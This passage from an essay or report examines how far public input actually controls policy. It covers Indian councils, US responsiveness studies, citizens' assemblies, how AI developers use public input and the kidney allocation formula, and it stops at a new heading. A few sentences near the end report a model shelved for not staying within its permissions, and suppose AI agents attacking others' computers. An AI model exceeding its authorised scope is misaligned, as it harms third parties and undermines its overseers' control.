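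They acknowledge a weakness in their requests data. Complaining is harder for women than for men, because custom limits where women can go and when they can speak, so the women who did complain may have had unusually strong views. The study also covers only two districts, and because it compares reserved councils with others in the same system, it does not show what councils would do if no posts were reserved anywhere. Radu Ban and Vijayendra Rao, who studied reserved headships in four southern states, published less encouraging results in 2008. Women heads there mostly did much the same as men. They did better where they had political experience and where upper castes had less power in the village, as one would expect if the power of the office varies from place to place.

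### Policies that match opinion and policies that follow it

No one assigns national policies at random, so researchers must rely on weaker evidence to study whether governments heed public opinion. They need to distinguish congruence, which means that policy matches what a group wants, from responsiveness, which means that policy changes because the group's opinion changes. If most tenants want a rent cap and their city has one, policy is congruent with their opinion. But if they later turned against the cap and the city kept it, policy would not have been responsive.

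Political scientists usually estimate responsiveness with an equation of this kind:

policy = a + b × support

Here b is how much policy changes as support rises, and a is a starting level that does not depend on support. In practice b measures an association, so it can be large even when opinion has no effect on policy. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) points out that even authoritarian governments take public opinion into account, so b doesn't measure control either.

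The best-known results come from the American political scientist Martin Gilens. He collected survey questions on 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. For each change, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Greater support in each group was associated with a higher chance of adoption, but the groups mostly favored the same changes. Support at the 50th percentile was almost perfectly correlated with support at the 90th (a correlation of 0.94).

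Gilens therefore looked only at proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the 10th and 90th income percentiles, there were 723. He estimated that if support among the affluent rose from a half to two-thirds, the chance of adoption rose from about 32% to about 39%, but if support among the poor rose by the same amount, the chance stayed at about 34%. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page analysed all the proposals at once, using a statistical correction for survey errors. They concluded that policy responded to the affluent and to organised interests, and hardly at all to the average citizen. Newspapers and television programmes reported the finding as evidence that the United States was an oligarchy.

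"Affluent" overstates how rich families at the 90th percentile are. In 2022 a family at that level earned just over $155,000, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they had detected came from a far smaller group of multimillionaires and billionaires, but surveys reach too few of them to test this.

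#### Getting one's way by coincidence

If two groups want the same thing and the government listens to only one of them, both get their way. Enns argued in the 2015 article *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that this can happen even when the groups differ. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of affluent people want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both questions, but more people in each group support the school funding. A legislature with time for only one bill would choose schools whichever group it followed, so middle-income people would get the same result even if it ignored them.

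In Gilens's data, support among middle-income and affluent people was within 10 points on 82% of the survey questions. Even on the rest, the two groups' levels of support were correlated at 0.68. Enns calculated that if policymakers had ignored the affluent and given the middle the influence the affluent seemed to have, policy would have been about the same.

Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that the affluent were still twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. He estimated that if the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 policies, or 1.1% of the total, would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004. This count treats every policy as equal, but 20 decisions on taxes or health insurance could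 matter more to a household than hundreds of others.

The two men agree that a group can often get what it wants without anyone listening to it, and that this can be a reason for concern. Such a group does well only while its wishes stay close to those of whoever has influence.

#### Why the data cannot settle who has influence

Other critics disputed the estimates themselves. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Enns has since objected on similar grounds to studying only the proposals on which groups differ.

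| Proposal | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| D | 30% | 50% | 25% |

Between proposals A and B, which the affluent like more than the poor do, the chance of adoption rises by 10 points as support among the poor rises by 20. The same is true between C and D. But when one pools all the proposals, the poor appear to have no influence, because the average chance of adoption is 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of them support a proposal. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts.

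These four rows do not show whether the poor have influence, because two different rules fit them equally well. One rule ignores the poor and sets the chance of adoption at 10% plus half the support among the affluent. The other gives both groups the same influence and sets the chance at 5% plus a quarter of each group's support, with a bonus of 10 points for any proposal that the affluent support more than the poor do.

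Enns found the same ambiguity in the real data. He first generated 1,000 artificial data sets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence. Gilens's method gave a typical estimate of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 it gives for the real proposals. When Enns allowed for the bonus in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. He then tested a correction for the paradox on artificial data in which policymakers followed only the affluent. The estimate for the poor was still 0.31, although they had no influence. He concludes that these data cannot show whether policy responds to any one income group. Earlier findings that American policy does not reflect women's opinions, or even runs against them, have the same flaw.

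The bonus might come from the influence of the affluent, or from billionaires, businesses and politicians who happen to share some of their tastes. It also doesn't always benefit the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Because the cut had more support among the affluent than among the poor, it belonged to the group of proposals that are more likely to pass, although most of the affluent did not want it.

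When Enns treated the public as a single group and compared it with 43 organised interests, proposals were more likely to become policy when they had more support from the public, business groups or mass-membership groups. The estimates for the public and for business were not statistically different. Enns doesn't claim to know that this is the true model. The data also include only proposals that a pollster thought worth asking about, so they can't show the influence of anyone who keeps an idea from becoming a proposal.

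A city that bought a language model to describe its residents would face the same problem. Suppose an auditor finds that four out of five council decisions match the model's account of what tenants want. The tenants may be influencing the council, or the council may be following homeowners who usually want the same thing. Better statistics might not show which is true, but an experiment like the Indian one could. On a series of minor planning questions, the city could choose at random which councillors receive the account of tenants' views before they vote. If those councillors vote no differently from the others, the account has no effect on their decisions, however accurate it is.

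### Citizens' assemblies in France and Ireland

Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people a role in politics, but usually not the final decision. In 2019 the French government brought together 150 people chosen by lot as the Citizens' Convention on Climate and asked them to propose fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to voters or to the ministries that could enact them.

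When the members reported in 2020, Macron immediately set aside three of their proposals. Ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many of the others. The government also planned a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

The government and its critics published very different counts of the surviving proposals. The government included measures it had adopted in part or in an altered form, while the critics counted only those adopted intact. Both counts measure congruence. Some of the proposals that became law may already have been on a ministry's list, and no count can identify them. The members plainly lacked a way to hold Macron to his promise. He had made it in public, so he lost some credibility by breaking it, but the convention could not put a bill before parliament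 or call a vote.

In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, also made up mostly of randomly chosen citizens, considered the country's near-total ban on abortion and recommended changing the constitution so that parliament could legislate on the subject. After a parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, the government put a repeal of the ban to a referendum in May 2018. Voters approved it by about two to one, and parliament then legalised abortion.

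The Irish assembly was advisory, like the French one, but Irish law allows the constitution to change only by referendum, so once the question was on the ballot, no minister could dilute the answer. Only parliament could put it there, however, and Irish governments have left many other recommendations from such assemblies unanswered. Such an assembly can inform a decision and perhaps hasten it, while voters control the answer to a single question that politicians have agreed to ask them.

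The comparison has limits. Campaigners had fought over abortion in Ireland for decades, and public opinion was already changing. The French members proposed a long list of taxes, bans and subsidies, each with its own opponents, and a referendum on all of them at once might well have failed. Giving the public the final vote stops officials from overruling a proposal, but voters can still reject it.

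### Being heard and accepting the result

People may care about being asked for their opinion even when it can't affect the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with students who had to work towards a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, others could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to make any difference, and the rest could not give it at all.

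Students who spoke before the experimenter made the decision judged the procedure fairest, as one would expect if people value a chance to influence the result. But those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who never spoke, even though the decision did not change. So people value a hearing partly because it treats them as worth listening to.

The stakes were low, and a student with a work target risks less than a tenant who may lose her home. The political scientists Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo found something similar in 2019 on a question closer to politics. They showed a representative sample of Americans news reports about imaginary decision-making panels that were either all male or half women, and whose decisions either advanced women's rights or set them back.

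A balanced panel made people more willing to regard the process as fair and to trust the institution, whatever the panel decided. It also made them more likely to accept the substance of decisions that went against women's interests, even though the women on these imaginary panels had not changed the decisions. This last effect seemed stronger among men, who tended to have less settled views on women's rights.

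These two experiments are a reason not to treat satisfaction with a consultation as proof that it worked. If people accept a decision more readily after being heard, or when someone like them was in the room, a council can win their acceptance without giving up any power, and may find this easier than changing the plan. Acceptance still has value, because every vote has losers, and a city will have less trouble carrying out its decisions if the losers regard the procedure as fair. The danger is that people will be given a hearing in place of influence while believing they have both.

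Women's presence in the Indian councils also had an effect of this kind, though the women who led them had real authority, such as the power to order a well. In Birbhum, women made up 9.8% of those attending village meetings where the headship was reserved for a woman and 6.9% elsewhere. Women had brought a request or complaint to the council in 20% of villages with a reserved headship, against 11% of the others. A woman in office may therefore encourage other women to speak, although Chattopadhyay and Duflo found no such change in Udaipur.

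The planning office could use a language model to send every objector an accurate summary of her objection and a courteous explanation of the plan, at very little cost. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's results suggest that some residents would then think the process fairer, even if no official read their objections. But residents might react differently to software than to a person, because a summary that costs the city so little is a weak sign of respect.

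A good test would assign objectors at random to three groups. The first would receive a standard acknowledgement, the second would receive the model's summary, and the third would receive the same summary with a written answer from a named official with the authority to amend the plan. The researchers would need to record both how fair each group thought the process was and how many amendments it obtained. If the second group thought the process was fairer than the first group did but won no more amendments, the summary would have made objectors more accepting of the process without giving them more influence over the plan.

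### A model in place of a member

A model that describes tenants accurately is like the women who headed the Indian councils in that both resemble the people they stand for and neither takes instructions from them. But the head's office gave her preferences a weight of their own in the equation for council policy, and no law gives a model's output any weight. A woman on a council can also refuse to support the budget until it includes a well. A model can draft that demand for her but can't vote on the budget.

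The people whose views the model reports cannot remove it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the work of Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, lists several ways to hold institutions to account without an election, including withholding money, supervision by another body, court action and damage to a reputation. Some of these could apply to the company that supplies the model. The city could refuse to pay for inaccurate summaries, and a newspaper could expose them. But the supplier's contract is with the city, and a tenant who thinks the model has misrepresented her can complain to the planning office, the body she was trying to influence.

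A city could make some of its spending depend on the model's output. For example, it might set aside a small fund for repairs in each district and pass a by-law dividing the money according to the model's estimate of what residents want. Tenants' shared wishes would then affect spending even though nobody had instructed the model, much as women in Birbhum obtained wells from a village council head who wanted them too. This would give tenants real leverage as long as the estimates kept up with their opinions, but they would have control only if they could also correct a wrong estimate and stop the city council from repealing the by-law when it disliked the result.

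## How AI developers have used public input

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked the public how AI models should behave, and they have almost always kept the right to disregard the answers. This makes the answers advice. A developer could instead commit to following them, which would give the public control over that decision.

### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much of a decision a developer has handed over. The paper starts with a unilateral authority, a body that can decide within its domain without anyone else's approval, such as a company that writes the rules for its own model. This authority may pass some of its power to a democratic process, in which the participants are equals at some essential stage. The process receives a remit, the question it has to settle, and produces a decision, which in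 the paper's example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A public panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
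| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rules take effect as written, unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition is met, for example when the company is about to deploy a model |
| L5 | Decides how decisions are made | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how to revise the rules |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one at L2 for releasing new models and L4 for the rules it trains them on. A company can also make a decision binding for a limited time, such as two years.

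The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives a rough idea of how much power shifts between the lower levels. Suppose a panel and a company each say yes or no to a proposed rule. At L1 the company's answer decides the result, so its power is 1 and the panel's is 0. At L2, if the company may veto for any reason, the rule takes effect only when both say yes. Each can change the result in half of the cases, so each has a power of 1/2. At L3 the panel's power is 1 and the company's is 0.

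These figures apply only after someone has proposed a rule. At L3, the company still decides whether to hold a process and writes its remit. It could ask the panel to choose between two persuasion rules that suit the company equally well, much like the planning office that chose which two plans went on the ballot. At L4, the company no longer chooses when to hold a process, and at L5 it also loses control over how the process works.

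Ovadya and colleagues modelled the levels partly on the engineering scale for self-driving cars, which also describes a gradual transfer of control. An older precursor is the eight-rung ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department, published in 1969. On the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation in order to educate or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because citizens may hear and be heard but cannot make officials act. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens a real share of the decision.

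On Arnstein's ladder, "informing" means that officials inform citizens, but at L1 it means that citizens inform the authority, which Arnstein would have called consultation. She also put dishonest consultation on a separate rung, whereas L1 can include both sincere surveys and public relations exercises.

### Promises and the ability to bind

The levels describe how much power a process has. Ovadya and colleagues use separate dimensions to judge whether a process is good enough to have that power. Several concern its quality, such as whether participants resemble the population, understand the issue and have time to reason about it. Others concern trust, including whether the public knows the process exists and whether outside watchdogs check what the authority does with the result.

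The two dimensions that matter most for control are both about delegation. Commitment is how far the authority has promised to follow the result. The ability to bind is whether it has the legal and technical means to hold itself to that promise. President Macron made a strong commitment to the French climate convention, but nothing bound him to keep it.

A company that promised in a blog post to obey a panel would also nominally be at L3, but it could soon break that promise. Participants have control only if the level is high and the company is effectively bound to its commitment. The company might bind itself legally by writing the panel's powers into its charter or signing a contract that a court would enforce. It might bind itself technically by giving the panel one of two digital keys needed to release a model.

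The table shows the results of the same tests for the main exercises. Ovadya and colleagues assigned the levels for Anthropic and Meta, and the levels for OpenAI follow from the same definitions.

| Exercise | Who took part | Who set the question | Who could refuse the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 adults in the United States | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | L1 |
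| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they recruited | OpenAI, then each team | OpenAI | L1 at most |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | OpenAI | L1 |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta, with Stanford University | Meta | L1 |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts | Appointed members | The Board, from cases that users or Meta refer | Nobody, unless compliance would break the law | L4 |
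| Meta's Oversight Board, on policy | Appointed members | The Board or Meta | Meta | L1 |

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. During training, a grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. The company's employees wrote the original list, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. Anthropic therefore worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask members of the public to help write a second constitution.

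Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they did not talk to one another or hear from experts.

The organisers made many choices about who took part and which statements they voted on. They excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. They supplied 21 statements to start the voting. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything it judged irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275 statements. One removed statement said that AI should report illegal activity. The organisers reasoned that changing the constitution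 could not give the model the means to do so.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how they chose among the rest. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and each statement s received a score for agreement across the groups:

score(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to pass. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with it, it scored 0.72 and narrowly failed. Group size did not affect the score. If group A contained 80% of the participants, and 95% of group A but only 60% of group B agreed with a statement, it would have 88% support overall but would fail with a score of 0.57.

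This rule protects a small group from a large one, but it also keeps divisive subjects out of the constitution. It excluded both the statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and the opposing statement that AI should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The participants therefore gave the model no instruction on that question.

The organisers based the threshold on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. This was sensible for a technical reason, since they knew the training method worked with a document of that size. But if the company's constitution had contained 150 ideas, more of the public's statements would have qualified with the same votes.

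Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a test of stereotypes, especially on disability and physical appearance. On contentious topics, it more often recast the question in positive terms instead of refusing to answer.

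Its answers to opinion surveys were also generally less like those of the American population than the other model's answers were. But the participants had written rules for a chatbot, such as one favouring balanced and objective information, and had not asked for it to reflect their opinions. People can therefore gain influence over a model while its survey answers become less like theirs.

It is harder to say how much influence they gained, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. The team also trained both models on the same prompts, and later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of them.

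Anthropic built the public's model for research, but Ovadya and colleagues report that the company also used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Anthropic's March 2024 documentation for its Claude 3 models describes a principle from the exercise that encourages respect for disability rights. Accessibility was one of the subjects on which the public's constitution differed from the company's, so the clause is fairly good evidence that the participants had some leverage, although Anthropic chose the clause and could have chosen none.

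Ovadya and colleagues point out that small changes could have raised the exercise's rating. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance its criteria for editing, accepting or rejecting the public's principles. With the same participants and votes, a binding promise to adopt the result could have made it L3.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey on the Model Spec

In 2023, OpenAI invited designs for a democratic process and later gave ten teams grants of $100,000 each. The teams tested methods such as video discussions between strangers and ways of condensing thousands of opinions into a few statements. They produced prototypes, and in January 2024 OpenAI set up a team to develop the ideas further. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour, and it said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

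OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the largest result of this work, a survey about the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings. They did not read the Model Spec itself. In a follow-up that reused the prompts, OpenAI lists the principles behind them, including expressing uncertainty, being empathetic, avoiding erotica and gore, and not helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. All of these concern how a model answers its users.

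OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared its rankings with people's. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures congruence. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec before asking the public, so the agreement cannot show that the public influenced the document. The figure also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules, so its rankings may sometimes have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the document.

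OpenAI used a reasoning model to search the disagreements for changes to the rules that would bring the rankings closer together, while a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes by hand. The researcher found points that the reasoning model missed, including how participants wanted a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, products in development and practical limits. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants and acknowledges that it may have misread their views.

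Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on the fate of three proposals.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Declined | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
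| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

The adopted proposal changed little. According to OwnYourAI, the old text already allowed "general persuasive political content", and both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or a demographic group. OpenAI calls such a change a clarification, meaning that what people wanted already fitted the principles. The company refused when participants wanted tailored political content, which the principles did not allow.

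The deferred proposal moved forward within two months. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotic content, and that its chief executive defended the decision against strong criticism. Many of the survey's participants had wanted this change, but OwnYourAI notes that OpenAI had also intended it before the survey, so it is weak evidence that participants had leverage. The people who objected in October had no more power over the decision than the participants did.

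### Meta's forums and its Oversight Board

Meta held its first Community Forum on generative AI in 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing material, discussed it in small groups by video, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities were willing to let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations if the user knew about it. The participants were better prepared than those in Anthropic's or OpenAI's exercises, but Ovadya and colleagues still place the forums at L1 because the results only inform Meta's policies and products.

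The Oversight Board has more power over a narrower subject. Meta created it to review decisions about what people may post, and funds it through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take their case to the Board, which chooses a small number to hear. Its ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Meta must reply to the Board's policy recommendations but can reject them.

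In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board reviewed a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up, but the Board overruled it in a binding decision, and Meta took the video down. The Board also made a nonbinding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which Meta declined to follow.

In January 2025 Meta relaxed its policy on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Oversight Board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily and had published no prior assessment of the effects on human rights. The Board could still overturn decisions about single posts, but it could not restore the old policy, a limit that matters more when Meta changes its rules for everyone.

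Ovadya and colleagues put the Board at L4 for individual posts because its binding decisions are a regular part of the system and do not depend on an invitation from Meta. They add that the Board was not designed to represent the public democratically. Its members are lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, and Facebook's users cannot elect or dismiss them. By contrast, participants in the Community Forums resemble the public, but the results are not binding.

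The Board nevertheless shows that a large technology company can give up final say over a defined class of decisions and continue to operate. A company could give a randomly selected panel the same power over disputed chatbot answers, for example.

### How developers decided their rules in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Anthropic staff wrote it and, according to the company, sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. The company did not describe anything like the 2023 exercise, in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them.

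OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes an internal process in which any employee may propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. Members of the public can send comments through feedback forms or criticise the document in public, and OpenAI says many changes began this way. It also says it is investing in collective alignment. These are all ways of informing the company, so the Model Spec remains at L1.

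OpenAI calls the Model Spec a tool for transparency and accountability. It does help users demand reasons, which is one part of accountability. A user who thinks a model has behaved badly can point to a sentence in the document and ask whether OpenAI meant the model to act that way. Because the text is published, people can also see when OpenAI changes its stated rules.

However, the user cannot impose a sanction when a model departs from the Model Spec. If the departure results from a fault in training, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the model or the Model Spec. Because OpenAI can respond to a departure by rewriting the document, the document constrains the company less than a law would and gives the user less to rely on.

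The same post uses "democratized access to AI" to mean that more people can use, understand and help shape AI. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish this common use of the word from their own, which concerns who makes decisions. For example, everyone in a country could have a free chatbot while one company alone decided how it behaved.

### Decisions on training and release

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

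OpenAI has not asked the public about anything like either decision. The survey's participants compared answers about politics, erotica and conspiracy theories, but nobody asked them what tests a model should pass before release or who should decide that training could resume. Farrell wrote in Programmable Mutter that the 2023 call had the same gap.

Yet the criteria that Ovadya and colleagues suggest favor public involvement in decisions like these more than in decisions about a chatbot's tone. They see the best case for sharing power where a decision burdens outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and where the effects are large enough to justify the effort of a democratic process. One of their examples is the safety threshold that a model must meet before release. A user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can change its settings or switch to a competitor, but someone whose bank or hospital is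 attacked by an AI agent may never have used the company's products.

People who wanted OpenAI to be cautious presumably welcomed both the pause and the shelved release. They got what they wanted because the company happened to agree with them, but they had no way to insist on either decision. Anyone who thought the restart was premature had no way to prevent it.

A developer's promise about future decisions does not solve the problem if the developer can retract it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its public pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

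Some bodies do have formal power over these companies. A committee of directors at OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of its board. Such arrangements can restrain executives who want to move too fast. But the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, and the trustees choose their successors, so the public cannot instruct or remove the members of either body. No outside body representing the public is known to have had a binding say in any of the 2026 decisions described here. Elected governments could gain a binding say through regulation.

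### Why developers keep public input advisory

Developers have reasons beyond self-interest for keeping the final decision. In OpenAI's survey, for example, many participants wanted models to write political messages tailored to particular people. They judged one answer at a time, and OpenAI points out that the survey did not ask them to consider what would happen if a campaign sent such messages to millions of voters. If the survey had been an L3 process on AI persuasion, OpenAI might have had to permit these messages. It was probably right to refuse, given how persuasive Hackenburg and colleagues found AI models to be.

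The example is a reason not to make that particular process binding, but it is less clearly a reason against making a better one binding. OpenAI chose to show people isolated prompts, without experts to question or other participants to argue with. A panel that had spent several weekends on political targeting might have reached the company's conclusion, or found a rule the company had missed. The risk is that a developer will run a cheap survey, find that the participants were poorly informed, and treat this as a reason never to share power.

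Ovadya and colleagues share the concern about poor processes. They warn that moving to a higher level too soon can commit an authority to a bad decision, for instance when participants are uninformed or an organised group has manipulated the vote. Such a failure could also destroy public trust in later attempts. They therefore recommend comparing a company with its own past and its competitors rather than with a democratic ideal, and raising the level as the quality of the process improves. The advice is sensible, but it includes no date or test for moving up, so a company that preferred L1 could cite it indefinitely. They also argue for their framework without testing whether higher levels lead to better decisions.

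Another reason is expertise. OpenAI writes that no single person can keep in mind everything that affects a model's behaviour, so it consults many departments. Ovadya and colleagues agree that the public should not settle technical questions, but they think that many questions about AI depend on values. For example, whether a model leaves its authorised scope in one test out of a thousand is a technical question, but deciding if that is rare enough for release requires judging how much risk people should have to bear and what gives a company the right to impose it on them. Citizens' assemblies have handled similarly difficult questions after hearing from experts.

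The law also limits what a public process can decide, but it does not rule out binding decisions. Directors have duties to their company and its shareholders, and a company must obey rules on matters such as privacy and child protection whatever a panel prefers. The definition of L3 already makes an exception for legally infeasible results, much as Meta may disregard an Oversight Board ruling that would require it to break the law.

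Speed is the most serious obstacle to a public say over training. Ovadya and colleagues sketch a citizens' assembly on AI persuasion that would meet for 60 hours over six full days and four evenings, but a company that discovers its agents attacking someone else's computers has to stop them within minutes. Ovadya and colleagues accept that emergencies weigh against sharing power, but suggest that a process designed in advance, at L4, could handle foreseeable kinds of urgent cases.

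Restarting is also less urgent than stopping. OpenAI's largest training run had been on hold for some time before it resumed, and a planned release usually leaves weeks to consult. A developer could keep the right to pause on its own, but need the consent of a standing panel, already briefed on the safety tests, before it resumed training or released the model. In Coleman's terms, the company would share the power to initiate while keeping all of its power to prevent. The panel would have a power of 1/2 over each restart, as long as the company could not dissolve it after a refusal.

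## Cases in which affected people sought a binding say

AI developers have so far chosen how much say to give the public. In other settings, people have demanded a say over software that affected them or accepted one that a company offered. The results were very different for kidney patients, screenwriters, Facebook users and volunteers on X. This section compares what was at stake for each group, what gave it power, what it won, and what the other side kept.

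### Kidney patients and the allocation formula

When someone in the United States dies and leaves a usable kidney, software ranks the patients waiting for one. The software applies a fixed formula and does not learn from data. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that about 115,000 people were hoping for a kidney, so a place near the top of the ranking can save a life. Congress made donated organs a national resource in 1984, and a nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the matching system for the government.

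The original formula relied mostly on waiting time. It could give a young donor's kidney to a patient with few years to live, or an elderly donor's kidney to a young patient who would later need another. UNOS began rewriting the formula in 2003, a process the technology scholar David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022).

Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, and many of them wanted each kidney to add as many years of life as possible. If a kidney would add 15 years to a 30-year-old's life and 6 years to a 65-year-old's, a formula that maximises years gained would give the kidney to the 30-year-old. A 2008 proposal followed this principle, which would have put older patients at a disadvantage.

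Patients and donor families could object with some effect because federal rules reserved at least a quarter of the seats on the transplant network's board for patients, donors and their families. About half had to go to transplant doctors. If the doctors held exactly half the seats, the patients and families a quarter, and everyone else a quarter, and each group voted as a bloc under simple majority, the doctors' power on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure would be 3/4 and the patients and families' 1/4. The network also held public debates and published forecasts of how each proposal would affect different kinds of patient, so people without medical training could see what they would lose.

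One patient had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that gradually destroys the kidneys, and had kept them working longer through healthy habits. The patient argued that a formula favouring the young would penalise this effort, because people who delay kidney failure are older when they need a transplant.

The next proposal would have given the youngest fifth of kidneys to the youngest fifth of recipients, and matched the rest so that donor and recipient were no more than 15 years apart in age. The federal government objected that this would break the law against age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

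The formula that took effect in late 2014 was a compromise. According to a presentation from Optum Health Education, the best fifth of kidneys go to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival before other adults, though a few groups, such as patients who are very hard to match, come first. This is close to the rule sought by those who wanted to maximise years of life. The survival estimate is based on age, diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants. Waiting time still counts heavily for most other kidneys, so older patients kept their place in the queue for most of those.

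Agreement took a decade partly because the participants wanted incompatible things. Each failed proposal led to new forecasts and another round of comments. The drawback was that UNOS kept allocating kidneys by the old formula in the meantime.

It is hard to tell how much the patients influenced the result. Stanford HAI reports that public comments helped support the case against using age, but government lawyers might have objected anyway. Robinson concluded that public input was critical, but that legal and political authorities limited what it could achieve.

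Doctors also kept control over who joined the waiting list. The National Academies explain that a transplant team evaluates each patient first, and the formula ranks only the people on the list. The long argument over age also left less attention for geography, although waiting times were up to 20 times longer in some regions than in others. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the regional boundaries, and the network changed the rule for lungs within days. She succeeded faster than a decade of consultation had because she could ask a court to intervene.

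### The writers' strike

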